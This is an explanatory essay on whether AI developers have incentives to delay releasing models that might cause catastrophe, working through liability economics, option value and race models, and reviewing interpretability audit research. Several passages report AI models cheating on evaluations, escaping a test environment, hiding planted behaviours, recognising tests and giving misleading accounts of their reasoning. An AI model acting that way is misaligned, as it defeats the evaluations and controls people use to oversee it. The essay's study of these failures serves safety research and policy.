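# Incentives for AI developers to delay release when catastrophe is possible

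## Who gains from a release and who loses if it goes wrong

A company that has finished training a new AI model must decide when to release it. Selling access brings in money immediately, but if the model is dangerous in a way the company missed, much of the damage may fall on people who never bought it, and in the worst case on everyone. Delay would give the company time to run more tests or to wait for better interpretability tools, which are methods for studying a model's internal workings to learn what it computes and why. The company's incentive to wait depends largely on how much of the possible loss it expects to bear itself.

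### Developers, release and internal use

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains and offers the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, reports that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can join them. A California statute of September 2025 defines a frontier developer by computing power, as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

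A developer releases a model by making it available outside the company, whether through a chat website, through an API that connects it to other firms' software, or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Internal use means using the model within the company, for example to write code or run research experiments. SB 53 treats the two separately. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but does not count giving outsiders access mainly so that they can test it. For internal use, a large developer must assess the catastrophic risk and send summaries to a state office, normally every three months.

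Developers usually use a model internally before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will put their most advanced systems to use in-house before anyone else has them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally" in the later stages of its development. Staff may also use a version with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code, change it and launch new training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

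### The catastrophes that people fear

Here, a catastrophe is a harm too large for the company that caused it to compensate, up to human extinction. SB 53 sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A rich lab could pay for a billion-dollar accident. The blogger thezvi estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026.

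One feared route to catastrophe is misuse, in which someone could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computer systems that run hospitals and power grids. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Smaller cyberattacks have already happened. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 that had used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets and broken into a few of them.

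The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through extreme sacrifice, if at all. For this to happen, Bengio and colleagues write, systems must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and be deployed where they have the access and opportunity. In February 2026 the same experts judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities. By November the news site Axios was reporting, from more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had given misleading explanations of their reasoning in safety tests, and that testers had at times been unable to control the models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarizes the Axios report.

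Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question covered all future advances in AI, but a lab has to act on the chance that a single release causes a catastrophe, which would be smaller and even less certain.

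### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, the owner of a coal-fired power station pays for the coal and is paid for the electricity, while people in a nearby town get asthma from the smoke. An owner who counts only the firm's own costs will burn more coal and spend less on filters than one who also counts the asthma. The textbook remedy is to make the owner pay for the harm.

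Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that training and deploying frontier systems creates risks, including catastrophic ones, that the developers do not bear. These risks are harder to tax than smoke, which an inspector can measure by the ton, because nobody has a comparable way to measure the risk that one more model adds.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) distinguishes between harm to a developer's customers and harm to everyone else. Harmed customers can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives the developer some reason to protect them, but the patients of a hospital that criminals attacked with a model's help have no business to take away. Bengio and colleagues add that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. The harm from a release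 that helped someone build a weapon years later could have all three features.

The benefits of a release also spill over to others. If a model helps researchers find a drug, patients who never paid the developer gain, and they lose out from a delay. Weil accepts that AI may bring such benefits, but argues that governments should reward them with grants, tax credits and prizes. Letting developers avoid paying for the risks they create would be a poorly targeted subsidy, because it would favor dangerous models as much as safe ones.

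Releasing a model brings its developer large, immediate gains. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, which it expected in December 2026. It will owe this money whether or not it has a new model on sale. A lab that holds a model back for more testing also risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

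### What a developer already stands to lose

A catastrophe would hurt the developer that caused it even without any new law, but most of the developer's losses would stop growing long before the harm did.

A developer's most obvious loss from a release that goes wrong is its customers. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, the L.A. Times reports, so losing both could do serious damage. But a company cannot lose more sales than it would have made, and it reaches that limit whether the accident kills a thousand people or a million.

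Reputation works in much the same way, but labs partly share one, so even a careful lab can suffer for another's mistake. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could set off a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

A company's share value reflects lost sales, a damaged reputation and expected lawsuits. Owners of the largest labs have so much at stake that they have a reason for caution. Anthropic, for example, was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in September 2026. Investors do watch safety news, though it is hard to tell how much it affects their decisions. In premarket trading on the day of the Axios story, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial sale price for the first time, but one morning's price does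 not show what caused the fall. Shareholders' losses are also limited, because a share cannot be worth less than zero.

The amount a developer could owe in lawsuits rises with the harm, up to a point. Anthropic told investors that it could face suits over harm from its models and acknowledged limits to its insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But claims from a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company, or no working court would be left to hear them, as Weil notes.

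The lives of the developer's own staff and their families are the only stake on this list that keeps growing as a catastrophe gets worse, up to extinction. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic warned that the labs are "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. A few thousand employees are a tiny fraction of eight billion people, but the prospect of their own deaths may influence their decisions far more than that fraction suggests.

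Concern for people outside the company can also lead a developer to delay a release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their leaders would do this and fear that profit will come first. Outsiders have little evidence of what a lab would do until it has to choose between safety and its own interests.

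### Cost share and full downside

The cost share is the fraction of the total loss from a catastrophe that a developer takes into account. It ranges from 0, for a developer that ignores the harm, to 1, for a developer that treats the whole loss to everyone as its own.

Suppose a lab expects $10 billion of profit from releasing a model, and the release carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, or 1% of $1 trillion, which is $10 billion. The lab's reckoning is then:

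expected gain = profit − (cost share × chance of catastrophe × total loss)

With a cost share of 1, the lab subtracts the full $10 billion of expected harm from its $10 billion gain and has nothing to gain from release. If the catastrophe would cost the lab only $50 billion in lost share value and damages, out of a total of $1 trillion, its cost share is 0.05. It then subtracts only $500 million, and release looks worth $9.5 billion to the lab.

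The lab's share of the cost also shrinks as the disaster grows. The same $50 billion would be half of a $100 billion loss, but only 0.05% of a $100 trillion one. A lab with limited wealth therefore has the weakest financial reason to guard against the events that would do the most harm. The example uses round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, and $1 trillion is far below any sum one might put on human extinction.

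### Choices between full release and holding back

A developer has options between selling a model to the whole world and withholding it. It can start with a small group of users and widen access if nothing goes wrong. It can offer the model only through an online service, where it can watch for misuse and cut people off. If it publishes the weights, it can do neither, because nobody can recall them. A developer can also limit access to customers it has vetted. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed offering their strongest models only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

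The most restrictive of these choices is to keep the model for internal use only, which people inside both labs have also debated. This removes most of the risk that terrorists will misuse it, though theft and rogue employees would remain risks. It does less to prevent loss of control, which depends on what the system can reach rather than on whether it has customers. A model with access to a lab's code and training runs can reach a great deal. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. That happened during testing, before any decision about releasing the models to customers.

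An incentive aimed only at release can therefore miss the danger from internal use, and may even push labs toward it. Internal use is valuable because a lab can use its best model to build the next one faster. By thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A lab that had to pay a charge on release could avoid it by using the model only internally, and still get much of this benefit. Kwon and Casper found this weakness in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2025, whose enforcement would apply only to systems that companies release externally. A rule that charged for harm, regardless of who was using the model, would cover internal use too, provided that someone could collect the money.

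### Would it wait, can it be charged, and what would go wrong?

If lawmakers made a lab bear the full loss from a catastrophe, whether it delayed release would depend on how much it would lose by waiting and how much a later test could reveal. Whether lawmakers can make the lab bear that loss depends on the law and the lab's finances, since a catastrophe may cost more than the lab owns. Trying to do so could also lead the lab to move its best models out of sight, avoid tests whose results could count against it, or withhold a model that would have done far more good than harm.

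A lab might wait two years if it would have to pay a trillion dollars for a catastrophe, but still release tomorrow because it knows nobody could collect the money.

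## When waiting for better interpretability tools pays

A lab that expects to pay for a catastrophe still has to consider whether delay would prevent one. If it releases the same model six months later without learning anything in between, it loses six months of sales and the danger is unchanged. Delay is worthwhile only when it brings information that might change the decision, such as the result of a test that nobody can run yet.

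### The arithmetic of waiting

In the earlier example, the lab's profit B is $10 billion, its chance p of causing a catastrophe is 1%, the total loss L is $1 trillion and the lab's cost share is s. If the lab waits, it loses a fraction d of its profit, here 20%, but gains a new interpretability test with a detection rate q of 50%, which is the chance that the test flags a dangerous model.

Some assumptions keep the sum short. The lab never releases a flagged model, the test never flags a safe one, and a catastrophe wipes out the lab's profit as well as costing it a share of the damage. (The simpler reckoning in the previous section let the lab keep its profit, so the figures here are slightly lower.) The value to the lab of releasing at once is:

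release now = (1 − p) × B − s × p × L

Waiting shrinks both terms, because the lab starts selling later and the test stops some of the dangerous models:

wait = (1 − p) × (1 − d) × B − s × p × (1 − q) × L

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is better when:

s × p × q × L > (1 − p) × d × B

The left side is the expected loss the test would save the lab, and the right side is the profit the lab would give up to get the test.

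With these numbers, the test prevents $5 billion of expected harm, of which the lab counts s × $5 billion. The delay costs the lab $1.98 billion, so it waits only if its cost share is above about 40%. A lab that bears the full downside (s = 1) would lose $0.1 billion on average by releasing now and gain $2.92 billion by waiting. The lab in the earlier example, with a 5% cost share, values immediate release at $9.4 billion and waiting at $7.67 billion, so it releases. Changing that decision would require putting almost $400 billion of the lab's own money at stake.

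The faster models go out of date, the shorter the delay that costs a developer 20% of a model's profit. If a model earns its profit evenly over a year before a newer one replaces it, that delay is about ten weeks.

The result also depends on p. If the lab put the chance of catastrophe below about 0.4%, it would not wait even with a cost share of 1, so an optimistic lab may release early whatever its cost share.

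### How good the test has to be

As the detection rate falls, waiting prevents less harm but costs just as much.

| Detection rate of the future test | Lowest cost share at which waiting beats releasing now | Value of waiting to a lab with a cost share of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | $7.92 billion |
| 50% | 40% | $2.92 billion |
| 30% | 66% | $0.92 billion |
| 20% | 99% | −$0.08 billion |
| 10% | none | −$1.08 billion |
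| 0% | none | −$2.08 billion |

Releasing now is worth −$0.1 billion in every row to a lab that bears the full cost of a catastrophe. If the detection rate is below about 20%, waiting is no better than releasing immediately, whatever share of that cost the lab bears. At a detection rate of zero, the delay loses $1.98 billion.

A lab that bears the whole loss from a catastrophe can also choose never to release the model, which has a payoff of zero in this example. It would prefer that to releasing now or to waiting for a test that catches fewer than about 21% of dangerous models. Making a lab bear the whole loss therefore leads it to delay release if a good enough test is coming, and to shelve the model otherwise.

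The detection rate q has to measure what the new test adds, because p is the risk that remains after the lab's existing tests. If it catches only models that the existing tests would also catch, q is zero, however well the new test performs on its own.

False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the test also flags 10% of safe models and the lab shelves those too, the lab loses another $0.79 billion on average, and the cost share needed to justify waiting rises from 40% to 55%. Most of the flags would also be wrong. Out of 1,000 models with a 1% risk each, the test would flag 5 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so a lab under pressure to ship would be tempted to dismiss every flag.

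### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the value of postponing an irreversible choice until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a wild area. A government that preserves the area this year can still develop it next year, but it cannot undo development. If it might learn in the meantime that the wilderness is worth more than it thought, preservation has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who treat the average outcome as certain choose the irreversible option too often.

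Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a company can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will permanently rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the company gives up a year of sales. The company should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable.

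A lab can partly reverse the release of an AI model unless it publishes the weights, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. The reasoning about the factory carries over, except that the losses fall on more than the investor. Tan (2026) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that models of this kind usually assume a failed investor loses only the money spent, while the damage from a misaligned AI would extend far beyond the company's own losses. The factory owner gets the whole benefit of waiting, but the information from the lab's test is worth $5 billion to the world and only s × $5 billion to the lab, which pays for the delay. Tan mainly studies how rivals can eliminate even that smaller value.

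Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the same problem for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth but may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if no danger appears. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a more productive technology more slowly. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt the technology too fast.

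In that model, information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people discover harms mainly by using AI, a delay postpones both the harm and its discovery, and faster adoption may be better, especially if regulators can reverse it.

In the lab's example, a limited release can be worth more than a delay. Suppose a trial with a few customers costs 5% of the profit, exposes the world to a tenth of the danger of a full release, and reveals half of the dangerous models that have not yet caused a catastrophe. To a fully charged lab, this trial is worth about $3.9 billion, compared with $2.92 billion for waiting. The trial is the better choice as long as it carries less than about 30% of the danger of a full release.

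This condition is plausible for many kinds of misuse, but much less so for loss of control, which may not depend on customers. A trial is also most informative about frequent, small harms. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists observing models in use alongside fixed tests and automated attempts to provoke bad behavior, since no lab can test a model in every situation it might encounter. But a lab that relied on observing use to discover a catastrophe would learn of it too late to prevent it.

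### What interpretability was supposed to deliver

Researchers can see every simulated neuron in a model and every connection between them, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains. The difficulty is working out what the activity means. Much of interpretability research involves trying to translate a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that a lab cannot reliably tell whether a model is deceptive by talking to it, just as one cannot reliably identify terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high chance of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, and weaknesses that users could exploit. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that "interpretability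 can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei also expected that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the interpretability "MRI" was ready. He therefore argues that democracies should use a lead over China to gain time for this work, and that even one or two years could be enough to matter. These countries would be giving up their lead for the option value of waiting.

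Waiting costs a single company far more than in the example. If a model earns its profit evenly over a year, a six-month wait costs half of that profit, and a lab charged for the full harm of a catastrophe needs a test that catches about 50% of dangerous models to justify the delay. A five-year wait would cost the lab all its profit from the model.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

No lab has a collection of models that it knows would cause a catastrophe, so no one can measure q directly. Instead, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and test whether people or AI agents who do not know what the fault is can find it.

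In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of researchers, three of which found the objective. The exercise showed that an audit can work, but it tested only one model, and human teams cannot repeat it once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or a bias against AI regulation. They trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model using ordinary conversation and one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its 10 guesses was right.

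With conversation alone, the agent found the behavior 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internals. It used a second AI to write many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. If this tool found everything that conversation did, it also found the behavior in about a third of the cases that conversation missed. In the lab's example, a detection rate of one third would justify waiting at a cost share of about 60%.

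Interpretability tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models that had received the most effective training against disclosure. One tool, which pushes the model's activations in the direction of honesty, led the agent to investigate faults that the models did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use evidence even when a tool had shown it to them.

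A newer method has done better on a harder task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary words, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The first copy was rewarded for descriptions that allowed an accurate reconstruction. The reward did not require descriptions to be true, or even readable, but they became more informative during training.

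Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether an AI agent could audit the 2025 model with the hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, which led to dozens of quirks, such as putting chocolate into recipes. An agent succeeded only if it found the cause of the quirks. Without seeing the model's training data, agents with the new tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

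This is a large improvement on a very low rate. Of the audits that would have failed without the tool, about one in ten succeeded with it. If that were the detection rate in the lab's example, a fully charged lab would give up at most about 10% of its profit for the test, or five weeks of sales. The tool did not bring up the hidden objective when the researchers trained it on activations from later in the model's processing.

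Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small part of the model in ways that researchers can read, while a natural fault might be spread more widely. The planted faults are also mostly quirks, such as a taste for chocolate, and nobody knows how far success at finding them carries over to finding a plan to escape human control.

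### Faults that arose by themselves

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behavior that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly drawn from real conversations, looked for odd responses, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. One model made a mistake about a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

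In a test built from these experiments, an AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behavior. Some agents could also use one of three interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and an overnight search for better ways to use the tools did not change it.

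The tools affected the agents' answers, but misled the agents about as often as they helped. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but the agent had to guess whether one had caused the other.

This test differs from a safety audit, in which a lab might be content to know that a model is concealing a goal without being able to predict every response. But an explanation that does not help anyone predict what a model will do is weak evidence that the model is safe to release.

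### Interpretability in the audits of 2026

Labs already use these tools before release. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The most important finding was that models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which may make them behave better.

In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the tool found signs 16% of the time that the model had recognized the test, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% on real conversations with users, which suggests that the tool picked up something real. As a check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the signs became less frequent or stayed as frequent. They caution that the percentages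 are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how often the model recognizes one.

In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while, according to the tool, thinking about how to avoid detection. The tool also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The tool's output suggested that the model assumed the user was not a native English speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers.

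The tool is better at giving auditors ideas than at certifying that a model has no dangerous goals, and Anthropic does not treat it as a pass-or-fail test. Its descriptions can be wrong, and sometimes refer to text that is not in the conversation, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long conversation.

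More obvious dangers are easier to catch. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could identify a model trained to openly sabotage the company. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let outside researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, examine its models' internals, mainly to monitor training runs. Tests during training could also reveal dangers from internal use, which a test just before release would come too late to prevent.

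### Whether the tools will ever be reliable enough

Some leading interpretability teams have stopped trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team turned in 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, as Smith wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had for years been to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. By December 2026 the team was giving priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

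Much of this evidence supports pessimism. Amodei estimated in his essay that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, while Anthropic had found about 30 million in a medium-sized one. Models have since become more capable and harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that waits for a test of its current model may find that the test does not work on its next one. And with 2027 a few weeks away, results such as 12% to 15% on one planted objective are far from reliably detecting most problems.

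Others think the pessimists misread the change of direction. A tool may be able to recognize deception without a complete account of the model, just as a doctor can detect a disease without understanding every cell. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simply nudging activations worked better than more complex methods. Lindsey presents the change at Anthropic as a response to greater need, since labs will have to read models' activations if models put less of their reasoning into words.

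There is also evidence that models may be easier to understand than researchers feared. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, have a single main job. (A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.) Many researchers had believed that neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough, while several interpretability researchers thought it merely good. thezvi considers it an important advance but does not think it shows that researchers will solve interpretability soon. Knowing what most neurons do is also not enough to know how the whole model will behave.

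How accurate a test needs to be depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the loss is $1 trillion, a lab that would have to pay for all of it should wait for a test even if the test catches only a quarter of dangerous models. If the loss were $100 trillion, releasing a model that had passed the test would make sense only if the test caught more than 99.2% of dangerous models, because even a small remaining risk would outweigh the profit. An imperfect test can therefore be worth waiting for when the possible harm is a very large accident. When the possible harm is close to extinction, a test like today's would justify withholding a model that failed it, but not releasing one that passed.

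### When a fully charged lab is too cautious

So far the lab's profit has been the only benefit of release. Suppose instead that release brings society $30 billion in total, of which the lab receives $10 billion and its customers and others receive the rest. If society loses the same 20% from a delay, it should compare:

release now = 0.99 × $30 billion − $10 billion = $19.70 billion

wait = 0.99 × 0.8 × $30 billion − $5 billion = $18.76 billion

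Society is better off with immediate release, but a lab charged for all the harm still waits, because it gets only a third of the benefit.

The mistake costs society only $0.94 billion here, but it can cost much more when no good test is coming. If the future test would catch only 10% of dangerous models, the fully charged lab prefers never to release, and society loses the whole $19.70 billion.

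One way to correct this would be to charge the lab a third of the loss, to match its third of the benefit. Releasing now would then be worth $6.57 billion to the lab and waiting $6.25 billion, so it would release now, as society prefers. But the lab would also spend too little on safeguards, because it would pay their full cost and count only a third of the harm they prevent. Charging the lab for all the harm and paying it for the benefits it brings to others, through the grants and prizes that Weil suggests, would correct the timing without weakening its incentive to spend on safeguards. However, the government would have to estimate those benefits, and labs would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

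The case for immediate release is also fragile. Some of the profit a lab loses by waiting goes to a competitor whose customers benefit just as much, so society may lose less than 20% from the delay. Society should wait too if it loses less than about 17%, or if the catastrophe would cost more than about $1.19 trillion with everything else unchanged.

The case for caution is much stronger when the catastrophe is extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs the extra growth that very advanced AI could bring against the chance that it kills everyone. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk cannot fall to zero. That preference reverses only if people's well-being can rise without limit as they grow richer, because a sufficiently prosperous future could then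 make up for the chance of having none. Even then, the planner would pay heavily to make extinction less likely.

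## Sharing in a catastrophe and being charged for it

Some people object that developers already bear the full downside of a catastrophe, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too.

Lab leaders acknowledge the danger but are building the technology anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. A reader's comment on the post suggests why someone who would die in a catastrophe might still take the gamble. Rapid progress in AI may offer a person who expects to die of old age a chance of living almost forever.

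The objection also leaves out competition. Fear of dying gives a lab a reason to wait only if waiting makes the deaths less likely, and it may not if a rival is about to release a similar model.

### A careful lab and a hasty one

A developer suffers a shared loss along with everyone else, no matter who caused it. An assigned loss falls only on the developer that caused the harm or took the risk.

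Imagine two labs, Careful and Hasty, whose new models each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Careful spends six months on tests that cut its risk to 0.5%, while Hasty releases immediately. Any catastrophe would cost each lab's owners $100 billion, whichever lab caused it. Careful's owners face a 0.5% risk from their own model and a 1% risk from Hasty's, for an expected loss of about $1.5 billion. Hasty's owners face the same expected loss. Careful's tests lowered it by $0.5 billion for both groups, but only Careful's owners paid for them.

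Suppose instead that the law charges any lab that causes a catastrophe $1 trillion. Careful's expected bill is $5 billion and Hasty's is $10 billion. Testing saves Careful $5 billion, and Hasty can get the same saving only by doing its own tests.

The difference is greater if the first lab to release takes the whole market and the other model never comes out. If Careful holds back, Hasty releases, and Careful's owners face a 1% chance of disaster instead of the 0.5% chance from their own model. Holding back therefore makes them worse off under the shared loss, but it reduces their expected bill from $5 billion to zero under the assigned loss.

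Shareholders have a similar problem. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power to tasks their owners did not intend, which raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Investors take their exposure to this loss into account, but each treats its probability as fixed, because one investor's decision barely changes it. In the simplest version of the model, the result can be too much investment in AI. (Pinter also gives an example with two industries in which one of them gets too little.)

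### Why the danger drops out of a race

Tan formally models the case of the two labs. Two competitors race to release artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work people can. The first to release is the leader, and the other is the follower.

Let V be the value of the prize, k the follower's share of it, p the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe, D the loss that each competitor would suffer, and I the leader's cost of release. The expected payoffs are:

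leader = (1 − k) × (1 − p) × V − p × D − I

follower = k × (1 − p) × V − p × D

The term p × D appears in both lines, because the catastrophe hits the follower just as hard. Subtracting one line from the other cancels it:

leader − follower = (1 − 2k) × (1 − p) × V − I

A competitor therefore prefers to lead whenever the prize is worth more than I / ((1 − 2k) × (1 − p)). The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. The probability of a catastrophe matters only because the leader collects nothing if one happens.

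Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive as long as its rival fears retaliation. Holding back avoids the loss, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

A lab with no rival would release only if its own expected payoff were positive. A planner who cared about both competitors would count the loss D twice, once for each of them. The table shows the smallest prize that would justify release in each case, if the winner takes everything (k = 0), release costs $1 billion and the chance of catastrophe is 1%. When D is $500 billion, the two competitors together lose $1 trillion, the figure used in the running example.

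| Who decides | Smallest prize that justifies release | If D is $500 billion | If D is $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab in a race, with no charge | I / (1 − p) | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion |
| A lab with no rival | (I + p × D) / (1 − p) | $6.06 billion | $51.5 billion |
| A planner who counts both losses | (I + 2 × p × D) / (1 − p) | $11.1 billion | $102 billion |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region". Suppose D is $500 billion and the prize is worth $5 billion. The leader expects to lose $1.05 billion and the follower expects to lose $5 billion. Both would be better off if neither released, but each would rather release than let the other do it. If the possible catastrophe were ten times as large, labs in the race would behave exactly as before, but the range of prizes for which they act against their own interests would grow.

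Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race by frightening people. It might persuade the labs that D is larger than they thought, but D does not affect their choice. A disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Charging the lab that goes first

A charge on the leader does not cancel, because the follower does not pay it. If the leader must pay C when its system causes a catastrophe, the smallest prize that justifies release becomes:

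(I + p × C) / (1 − p)

This equals the planner's threshold when C is 2D, or $1 trillion in the example. Tan calls this the double liability rule, but 2D is the whole loss rather than twice the harm, because the model contains only two competitors. The charge has to equal the whole loss because the leader's own part of it has canceled out.

In reality, most victims would work for neither lab, and the matching charge would be the loss to everyone. That charge would equal the full downside, a cost share of 1, all of it assigned loss.

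A smaller charge still helps. At $500 billion, the threshold rises from $1.01 billion to $6.06 billion.

No company or government could put up twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan concedes, and no court could collect it after an extinction. Tan would therefore require a deposit in advance, which a lab would lose if it released without a safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. Under the formula, by contrast, the leader pays only if its system is unsafe. Because an uncertified release would make losing the deposit certain, a deposit of only 2 × p × D, or $10 billion in the example, would create the same expected cost. The regulator would then have to estimate p, which the formula leaves to the lab.

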